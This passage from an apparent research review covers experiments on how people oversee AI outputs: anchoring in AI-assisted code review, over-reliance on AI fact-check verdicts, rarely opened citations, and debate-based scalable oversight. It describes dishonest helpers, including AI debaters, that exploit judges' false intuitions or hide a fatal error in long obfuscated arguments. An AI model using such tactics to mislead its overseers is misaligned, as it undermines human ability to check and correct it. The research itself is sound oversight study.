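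This is *anchoring*, in which a starting point limits how far people move from it. The developers spent time checking the AI's comments rather than simply accepting them, and even those with the complete list were no faster than those who worked unaided. But they focused on the places the AI had flagged and checked the rest less carefully. The final reviews that started from GPT-4's output had more low-severity issues but no more serious ones. For example, GPT-4 missed a function that converted numbers to base 8 when it should have used base 16.

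Four experiments at Meta also suggest that reviewers feel obliged to check whatever they are shown. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), an AI drafted code to resolve reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these drafts, and engineers said they felt they had to vet the drafts before accepting a change. Collapsing the drafts on the reviewer's screen removed the delay. The time reviewers spend on evidence therefore depends partly on what the screen shows them, even if other evidence is more worth reading.

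Tufano and colleagues' trial used GPT-4, which is now far out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a current model. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still relied on the trial as evidence that people over-trust AI reviews, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) called for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written changes.

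Better AI reviewers would make anchoring less harmful, because fewer defects would lie outside the flagged lines. But in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on known defects from real projects, the best systems caught only about a third. Developers would also find it hard to tell from an AI reviewer's comments how much it had missed. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, made useful comments 78% of the time but caught only 8.1% of the known defects. Two of the three set-ups in the benchmark could not run code, so a current agent that can run tests may do better.

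At work, developers are much less deferential to AI comments than the participants in the 2024 trial. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 60–70% of AI review comments go unresolved. A developer in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* says the first versions of one review bot were "super noisy", so people learned to ignore it. The comparison is loose because the trial measured whether reviewers kept a comment, while the field data show whether anyone acted on it. Still, anchoring may fade after a tool has wasted people's time, and they may then ignore its good comments too.

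### Code with an AI label

Reviewers might also look at code differently because they think an AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of an invented AI tool. The labels rotated, so some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it.

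Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. On one 25-line passage they spent about 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%. Short eye movements suggest close, line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The length of participants' eye movements didn't change, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that they spent more time without being more thorough, although many believed they had been more thorough.

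That conclusion depends heavily on one measure. Someone who stares at a line while working out what it does is arguably being more thorough, and Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which looking longer at buggy code was associated with finding more bugs. They planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so their study can't show whether the extra time helped. Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the passage and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt.

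*Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), a smaller study, had ten students review six bug fixes, each labelled as the work of a human or a repair program. The students looked more at the code when the label named a human and more at the tests when it named the program. Their accuracy, speed and acceptance rate did not differ significantly between the two labels, but with ten people the study could have detected only a very large difference.

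The two studies are compatible, because Khojah and colleagues gave participants no tests. One engineer in their study described glancing at AI code for anything stupid and otherwise relying on test cases. If reviewers generally do this, an AI label shifts their attention from the code, which takes effort to interpret, towards test results, which are a simpler cue. But the practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they trusted test coverage less for AI-written changes, and data from ten students in 2020 are a weak basis for contradicting them.

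### Why reviewers miss defects

Fatigue could explain the file-order result, and *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) lists it among the known causes of poor reviews, but the change had only about 250 lines, so participants may have decided they had done enough before they got tired. Reviewers at work face far more code. In the open-source AI projects that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines, regular contributors' median output of code nearly tripled between early 2024 and mid-2026. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes that used AI and to 46% for the rest. The fall in both groups suggests that reviewers are short of time in general, not just indifferent to AI-written code.

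Even when reviewers know what to look for, they miss some flaws because they lack skill. Braz and colleagues told some participants to focus on security, and most of those who still missed the MD5 flaw blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. Years of experience did not significantly predict success in that study or in the file-order experiment, so the knowledge that matters seems to be about specific flaws. The one person who found the log leak without any instruction worked at a bank that warns its staff about that mistake.

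The best explanation for reviewers missing the null bugs and the MD5 flaw is that they weren't looking for that kind of fault. A short prompt greatly improved detection in both cases, though the code stayed the same. The log leak may be different, since a reviewer has to work out what data the error message contains. Participants who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the leak, but time made no significant difference for MD5. This is consistent with the leak requiring reasoning and the MD5 flaw only recognition. But the difference between the two estimates could again be due to chance, and people who find a flaw also need time to write it up.

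None of these experiments was designed to detect underweighting in the strict sense. Most counted a defect as found only if the participant wrote a comment describing it, so a reviewer who noticed a defect but thought it too minor to mention would be counted the same as one who never saw it. When participants explained why they hadn't reported a defect, they said that they had overlooked the line, hadn't known the danger, or had assumed someone else had dealt with it. Hardly any described seeing the defect and discounting it, although people may not remember or admit doing so.

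The closest thing to a test comes from Tufano and colleagues' trial, in which one group of developers received the complete list of planted issues. They almost always kept comments that identified and explained a fault. This is only weak evidence against underweighting, because developers also kept most of GPT-4's less important comments, and leaving a comment in place takes no effort, whereas rejecting a change that has passed its tests makes more work for a colleague.

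## Experiments on fact-checking with and without AI help

Fact-checking experiments can separate evidence from a verdict, which the code review experiments rarely did. A participant reads a claim, such as "strawberries are a good source of vitamin C", and decides whether it is true. The researchers, who already know the answer, can give some participants a source that bears on the claim, others an AI's verdict, and others both. The verdict takes a second to read, while the source may take minutes. If people use the source well on its own but badly when it comes with a verdict, the source's difficulty alone can't explain why they use it badly.

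### Passages and explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran an early comparison of fact-checking with and without AI help. They recruited 80 people online, who each judged 20 claims that other people had written to mislead fact-checkers, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons" (which is true). Checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. Some participants had no help, while others saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict, or both. ChatGPT, then running on the now long outdated GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

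| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were about as accurate with ChatGPT's explanations as with passages (74% versus 73%) and took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations were less accurate than people with no help.

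People who saw both the passages and ChatGPT's verdict took slightly longer than those who saw only the passages, so they probably read the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right less often than the passages-only group. If that difference is real, a verdict can change how people use a source they have read, as well as whether they read it. However, each group had only 16 people and the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

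Some participants also misread the evidence. One false claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. A participant looked through the articles, found only a couple of tours, and still judged the claim true, despite a correct explanation from ChatGPT that the evidence did not support it. Misinterpretation was the most common reason that people with both kinds of help went wrong despite a correct explanation, accounting for 38% of these errors.

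### Quotations without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity*, by Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a larger experiment with more realistic material. The experiment used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority's label as correct.

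The researchers built a fact-checking assistant from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, and copies out the most relevant quotations word for word. It then explains what the quotations imply for each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. They could show or hide each part of the output separately.

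The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a typical rater working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better, so Jain and colleagues concentrated on these. They divided online raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no AI help, and the other nine each saw a different version of the AI's output. All the raters could search the web, so the AI's quotations mainly saved them the work of finding evidence.

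| Help | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The paper also gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3% in one place, but only 67.3% fits the breakdown. The 45% figure is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

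Search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made almost no difference (raters were right 68.7% of the time overall), so the benefit seems to have come from the selection of quotations. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but led to heavy over-reliance when it was wrong. Raters who saw the AI argue for both answers, a simple form of debate, were right 64.9% of the time.

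The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the evidence of over-reliance. Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of AI help with no help, and even if none of them had any effect, there would be up to about a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong. Quotations were also not significantly better than most of the other versions. A follow-up with 264 people found 75.1% accuracy with quotations, but people who had already practised the task could take part, so it can't confirm the size of the effect.

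### Did the verdict stop people from reading?

Jain and colleagues did not record whether raters opened the linked pages or read the quotations. Raters who saw a verdict might have skipped the evidence, read it in a way that fitted the verdict, or understood it but given the verdict more weight.

Raters took longer with every version of the assistant than without it, so those who saw verdicts were not just copying them. They took longest when they had only search results, and quotations also slowed them down considerably. Raters evidently spent time on evidence once the assistant had found it, and those with quotations made better decisions. We would expect this if they had previously been leaving evidence unread to save effort, although the assistant may also have found better sources than they would have on their own.

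If raters accepted the AI's verdicts only to save effort, higher pay should have made them more careful. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Among raters without AI help, this bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, so it seems to have made people try harder. But it did not reduce over-reliance among those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, which gives less support to the effort explanation. The test isn't decisive, because a rater who expects to finish well below 80% earns nothing extra by getting one more answer right.

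Practice changed the results more than pay did. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, perhaps because practised raters could find good evidence themselves. The fullest version of the assistant, which also showed the AI's confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. The AI was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so deferring to it could reduce accuracy more now that raters were better at the task.

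### When following the verdict is reasonable

People can weigh the evidence well and still have poor accuracy on the AI's mistakes. Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A person who knows this and has no other information should, by Bayes' rule, side with the AI whenever the two disagree. Doing so raises the person's accuracy from 70% to 90%, but it also makes the person wrong whenever the AI is wrong.

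Whether to show a verdict depends on how often it is right. If the rates in the Google DeepMind table stayed the same, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts would outperform raters who saw only quotations once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller versions worked better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident, but on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping.

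The AI's verdict deserved little weight on the 280 difficult sentences. If the AI's errors were equally common in both directions, its verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 (0.605 divided by 0.395). An unassisted rater's own judgement had a ratio of about 2.1. A Bayesian rater who knew both ratios would therefore have kept their own judgement when the AI disagreed.

Raters who saw the AI's verdict without its confidence didn't know that the AI was unusually unreliable on these sentences. They had read warnings that it could be wrong, but might reasonably have expected it to be right more than 60% of the time. Raters who also saw the AI's confidence had less reason to over-rely on it, since they could see that its confidence was at most 62%, but they still did. This fits the finding of Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler that people infer too much from weak evidence. It also suggests that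 overseers could neglect evidence that takes effort to interpret even if they don't particularly dislike difficult reading, because an overseer who trusts a weak verdict too much can let it outweigh a quotation they have read and understood.

### A probability without reasons

People sometimes give an AI's verdict too little weight. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an AI correctly identified 90% of false political headlines. Seeing its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas seeing fact-checks written by people did.

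The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which found the overconfidence mentioned earlier, measured more precisely how people respond to AI predictions. In its first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw a probability from GPT-4o that each statement was true, without reasons, and a link to a Google search on the subject. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements with a probability of 80% were true, and they explained this in the instructions. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of earning another $20.

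If the AI's probability is $x$, someone who simply sides with the AI will be right with probability

$$\max(x, 1-x)$$

On average, a Bayesian can never do worse than the AI alone, because siding with the AI is always an option. The participants did do worse when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%. At 81%, they were right about 79% of the time. They did better than the AI when it was unsure. At 50%, where its prediction was no better than chance, they were right about 62% of the time. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so participants were 73.5% accurate overall, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

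These participants relied too little on a strong signal and the Google DeepMind raters relied too much on a weak one, which is consistent with people not adjusting enough for a signal's strength. The Google DeepMind assistant's reasons may also have made its verdicts more persuasive than a bare number, since raters over-relied most when they also saw its reasoning and quotations. But raters who saw only the verdict and its confidence also over-relied on it, though less, so the reasons probably don't explain the whole difference. With the verdict alone, the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant.

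The overconfidence behind participants' weak response to GPT-4o was most marked among people who said they had not used an outside source. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. In many cases, they seem to have preferred a hunch, which took no effort, to a better prediction from the AI. The information they overrated also included whatever they had found by searching, and overrating that could look like the opposite of neglecting evidence that takes effort to interpret.

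Participants clicked the search link for 36% of statements and said they had used some outside source for 64%. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. Much of this reduction was sensible because, ignoring the $20 prize, a search that always revealed the truth would be worth 17.5 cents on average when the AI gave a probability of 50%, but less than 2 cents when it gave 95%.

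### How much of the prediction to show

If a confident prediction discourages people from checking, hiding it might improve their decisions. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues used the first stage to predict how accurate people would be under five policies.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's prediction | 67.3% |
| People see one of three levels of probability | 73.2% |
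| People see the exact probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its prediction | 75.1% |

The researchers then tested all five policies on new participants. Each result was within 1.6 percentage points of its predicted value, and the main comparisons came out as expected. Hiding the AI's prediction did not help, because seeing it helped people more than the resulting drop in checking hurt them. Once the AI had handled the cases where it was confident, showing people its predictions for the rest made almost no difference, because a probability near 50% provides little information.

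The Google DeepMind results suggest giving people quotations in such cases instead. Jain and colleagues used the AI's judgement for sentences where its confidence was high, and the majority judgement of raters given quotations for the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unassisted and 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, so the gain could be smaller on new ones. With practised raters, quotations barely improved the combination's accuracy (90.5%, against 90.3% without them).

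People also have less to add when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024 with GPT-4o, which was then a leading model but had no web access. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate at this task than the AI alone. The estimate uses the original participants' behaviour, so it assumes that people would respond to a probability from a newer model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

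### Sources that people rarely open

Chatbots often cite evidence that takes effort to check, and people usually don't check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some answers came with one or five numbered citations, and participants could see a source's web address by hovering over its number. They did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%.

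Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, but the students rarely used the references. They paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. Most systems still received satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5.

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants clicked a search link for 36% of statements. They earned money for correct answers, which may partly explain the higher figure, although the tasks and links also differed. The low rates don't show that people open too few sources, because someone who asks a chatbot an idle question may lose nothing by believing a wrong answer.

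The mere presence of a citation does raise trust. Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, in which people saw AI answers to questions about vaccines, gun control and other public issues. Adding reference links raised average trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Trust was not significantly lower when one of the links was broken or led to an irrelevant page. People with links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made about one extra click for every three answers, but they showed no sign of noticing the bad links.

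This effect is small, and some of it may be justified. If well-supported answers have citations more often than invented ones do, a citation is weak evidence that an answer is right, even to someone who never opens it. A citation is no longer evidence if the system adds links whether or not they support the answer. Li and Aral replaced only one link in an answer, so a person could open a working one and have no reason to lose trust.

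Ding and colleagues replaced every citation in some answers with sources from other people's questions. People trusted these answers less than answers with relevant citations, but more than answers with none. One citation raised trust as much as five. People also trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. Ding and colleagues take this to mean that people check when they already have doubts, but some may have lost trust because of what they found.

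Citations can help when people use them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) identifies accurate and relevant sources as a promising way to help people rely on AI answers when they should. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), earlier work suggests that people engage more with evidence built into the answer than with links to other sites.

### Where professional fact-checkers look

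Opening a source doesn't help much if the reader then judges it by its appearance. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites on social and political issues. The historians and students often trusted features that are easy to fake, such as an official look.

Stanford News (2017) reports that historians and students read "vertically", staying on a website to decide whether it was reliable, while fact-checkers read "laterally". The fact-checkers scanned the site quickly, then opened new browser tabs to find out what other sources said about it. They also looked over a page of search results before choosing one to open.

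The fact-checkers were right to spend less effort on the page in front of them. An organisation that wants to mislead people controls every word of its own site, so even an hour of close reading may reveal little, while a few minutes of searching elsewhere may show who funds it. The historians were willing to read difficult material, since evaluating sources is part of their profession, but they put their effort into evidence that could not settle the question. An overseer could make the same mistake by studying an AI's long explanation of its answer and never looking for a source that the AI did not choose.

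## Experiments with human judges in scalable oversight

In scalable oversight experiments, a human judge tries to answer a question with help from others who have the text or expertise that the judge lacks. The judge usually sees only what these helpers choose to show and can't consult other sources. Researchers design the experiments this way to imitate a future in which AI systems have information that their overseers can't check. The researchers know the right answer and count how often the judge finds it.

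Many of these experiments use questions from QuALITY, a reading test built mostly on science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers pick questions that people tend to get wrong after a quick look at the story but right when they have unlimited time. The stories aren't technical, so the effort of interpreting them is mostly the time spent reading.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single helper argues for one answer. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

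### Two debates that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The 194 judges then had 90 seconds with the whole story. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' excerpts, and some saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments. Clicking on an excerpt took the judge to that place in the story, so judges could check whether a writer had quoted out of context.

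The excerpts helped the judges, but adding the arguments did not. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges got 68% of these right with the story alone, 73% with the excerpts, and 72% with the excerpts and arguments.

Judges with arguments took a median of 57 seconds, only three seconds longer than judges with excerpts alone. Two full-length arguments take well over half a minute to read, so many judges probably skimmed them or spent less time on the story. In a later survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them.

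Every ten extra words in an argument made the judges 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right answers were not longer than arguments for wrong ones. Length therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the judges should have given it no weight.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added written rebuttals, in case the earlier arguments had failed because neither side replied to the other. The 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly without the arguments and rebuttals and 72.2% with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers, judges abstained more often, but the arguments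 still didn't help. Bad writing probably wasn't the reason, since two people who rated a sample of the arguments gave them an average score above 7 out of 10.

In both experiments, the best-performing comparison group already had the excerpts that the two sides had picked. The results therefore show how little argument adds to well-chosen evidence, and are less informative about whether debate is better than nothing. Similarly, quotations helped the fact-checking raters at Google DeepMind, but an AI's arguments for both answers did not.

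### Judges who never see the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let judges read any of the story except what the debaters quoted. The human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, stood in for more capable AI systems. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted these quotations so that judges knew they were genuine, but judges could not see the surrounding text.

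Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was only just statistically significant. They saw an average of 3.5% of the story during a debate. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy (78% against 80%), partly because GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges often noticed.

Michael and colleagues also classified the reasons for the judges' mistakes. The judges made only about 25 mistakes in each setting with human helpers, and one mistake could have several causes.

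| What went wrong | Share of mistakes in debates | Share of mistakes in consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest helper left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest helper | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest helper exploited a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| The judge relied on a helper's superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
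| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest helper | | 52% |

In consultancies, the decisive evidence often didn't reach the judge. Debate mostly solved that problem, but the judge then had to notice the evidence and wait for the other side's reply.

The scoring rule made judges pay for more evidence, which few other experiments do. A judge's score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who is 95% sure, and justifiably so, expects to lose about 0.29 points by stopping. Another round is worth buying only if it should remove more than a sixth of that loss.

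Judges gained an average of 0.09 points per round from debates between people, nearly twice the penalty for requesting a round. They gained 0.01 or less per round from consultancies and from debates between AIs, yet they kept requesting rounds. They would have scored better in those settings by stopping at once and reporting 50%. So some judges requested too little evidence in debates, but judges also requested too much when it was nearly worthless. They earned an hourly wage whatever their score, which may have made them less careful about the penalty.

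Judges were also overconfident, which may be why some stopped too early. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate between people, they were right 88% of the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved AI models' debates by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive. Software checked the quotations against the story under debate, and the researchers told judges to trust only those that matched. The human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. People who can read the whole story get at least 89% of such questions right, so a debate of no more than 900 words was almost as useful as the story.

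Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the helpers were. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This could be because the story contains more good quotations for the right answer, and a skilled debater finds them. The judges in this test were AI models, and human judges may respond differently.

Debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points in both of these experiments, but judges could not read the story themselves. Shi and colleagues conclude from the literature that debate helps mainly when the debaters know things that the judge doesn't. The main comparisons also had no group that saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so we can't tell from them how much of the benefit came from the quotations, a question that the results of Parrish and colleagues raise.

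### Judges with opinions of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people often already have opinions, unlike the plot of a story they haven't read. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued one side or both over three rounds, citing reference sources. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after the arguments.

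Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for judges with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was 4.7 percentage points and not statistically significant.

Judges often switched when a consultant argued against their first answer, in 75% of sessions if the consultant was right and in 51% if the consultant was wrong. They could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but a single well-written case could still persuade them of a false claim. Hearing both sides made them less likely to give up a correct answer, which judges with mainstream views did in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies.

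These judges often moved too far towards the evidence in front of them, which underweighting can't explain. They probably gave too much weight to one-sided arguments, which are weak evidence because someone can usually write one for either answer.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can only work if the honest side can show what is wrong with a false argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020) tested debates between people and reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

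Suppose an argument has 100 steps that each take an hour to check, and the judge thinks it equally likely that every step is sound and that exactly one is wrong. If the judge checks ten steps at random and finds no error, the probability that the argument is sound should rise only from 50% to 53%, because checking ten steps would miss a single error 90% of the time. A judge who skipped those ten hours of checking would therefore neglect little of value.

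In the cattrs case, a note pointing to step 8 would have saved the reviewer most of the work. Here nobody can write such a note, because the honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but no better idea than the judge where the error is. Saying that there must be an error somewhere doesn't help, since a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. The judge will either reject good arguments by accepting this objection or accept obfuscated ones by dismissing it. A summary or a highlighted line can't help either until someone finds the error.

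The QuALITY debates rarely had this problem. Michael and colleagues found that only 4% of the mistakes in debates happened because the debate was hard to follow even for an attentive judge. They expect some harder questions to lead to arguments too complex to judge, and they hope judges would then report being unsure instead of being confidently wrong. This requires judges to recognize when they can't evaluate an argument, but the judges in the study were overconfident when they felt most certain.

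Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then disputes one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

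The estimator never has to identify the error. In the example, it could give each of the 100 steps a 99% probability of being correct. If errors in different steps are independent, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being sound. A prover that can't identify the wrong step can't show that any particular estimate is mistaken.

But a sound argument that needs all 100 steps would also fail under the same estimates. The mathematical guarantee therefore applies only to true claims with arguments that still hold if these probabilities change slightly, and nobody knows how many important claims have such an argument. There also seems to be no published experiment with human judges. People would judge only short claims in such a debate, so they would have less opportunity to neglect long evidence, but a consistent bias on the short claims could still produce a wrong answer to the main question.

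### When the judge knows what the AI thinks

A consultant who is wrong half the time is a useful comparison for research, but most AI models that people consult are right more often. A judge who accepts every answer from a model that is usually right will be highly accurate but catch no errors.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied judges who know the AI's answer and know that the AI is usually right. They began by reanalysing data from Bowman and colleagues (2022), who had found that people chatting with an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. People did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered a question themselves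 if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

This strategy can produce an impressive result without anyone weighing evidence. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives 65% accuracy, and a model answers 60% of every kind of question correctly. If the person defers to the model instead of guessing, they get 72% right, which is better than either alone. If the model improves to 95%, the strategy gives 96.5%, so the person adds only 1.5 percentage points.

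The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But as the explanation predicts, the pattern was absent for questions about long stories, where people would rarely have known the answer beforehand.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the first of two new experiments in detail in *Confirmation bias*, a longer version of the paper. In that experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which itself answered three of the four correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

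People who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model itself (75%). Those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the chat-only group. They moved less towards the model's answer than the chat-only group did. They also did better when the model was wrong, although this comparison was exploratory.

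The participants also estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct, which averaged about 53% before the conversation and 81% after it. A Bayesian who knew only the model's answer and its 75% accuracy would have moved from 53% to 77%. So people gave the model roughly the weight its accuracy justified, even though the researchers had told them only that it was right more often than wrong. But they couldn't reliably tell from the conversation when to trust it less.

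In the main experiment, participants had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and gave a new probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

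GPT-4's suggestions didn't help participants, who were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without them. For the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer, so participants may have spent much of their time on unhelpful evidence.

In both groups, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching the web, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

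Finding no contradiction can be a good reason to become more confident. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A Bayesian who starts out 75% confident that an answer is right should rise to 80% after finding no contradiction and drop to 33% after finding one. But across all the wrong answers, average confidence would fall from 75% to 66%.

Whatever the particular numbers, a Bayesian who knows how reliable a search is can't expect to become more confident, on average, in wrong answers. Unless the twelve questions were unusually misleading, the participants must have misread what they found, given it the wrong weight, or overestimated their chances of finding a mistake. Overestimating those chances seems especially likely for people researching surgery or evidence law for the first time.

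A desire to save effort is a less convincing explanation, because participants in the second wave earned an extra $15 for a correct answer and their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the 106 people in the main experiment, but their scores varied much more. Two did better than everyone in the main experiment, and two did worse than almost everyone in it. We would expect this if people who saw the AI's answers mostly followed them, because their scores would then be close to the AI's 75%. But people were not randomly assigned to the group of ten, and the group is too small to show whether seeing the AI's answers held back the people who were best at research.

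Recchia and colleagues add that hiding the AI's answer may not be enough, because judges can often guess it. A judge deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals may believe it from the start because it is so capable at everything else. That judge would begin a debate already leaning one way, unlike the QuALITY judges, who nearly always started close to 50%.

### Errors that judges stop catching

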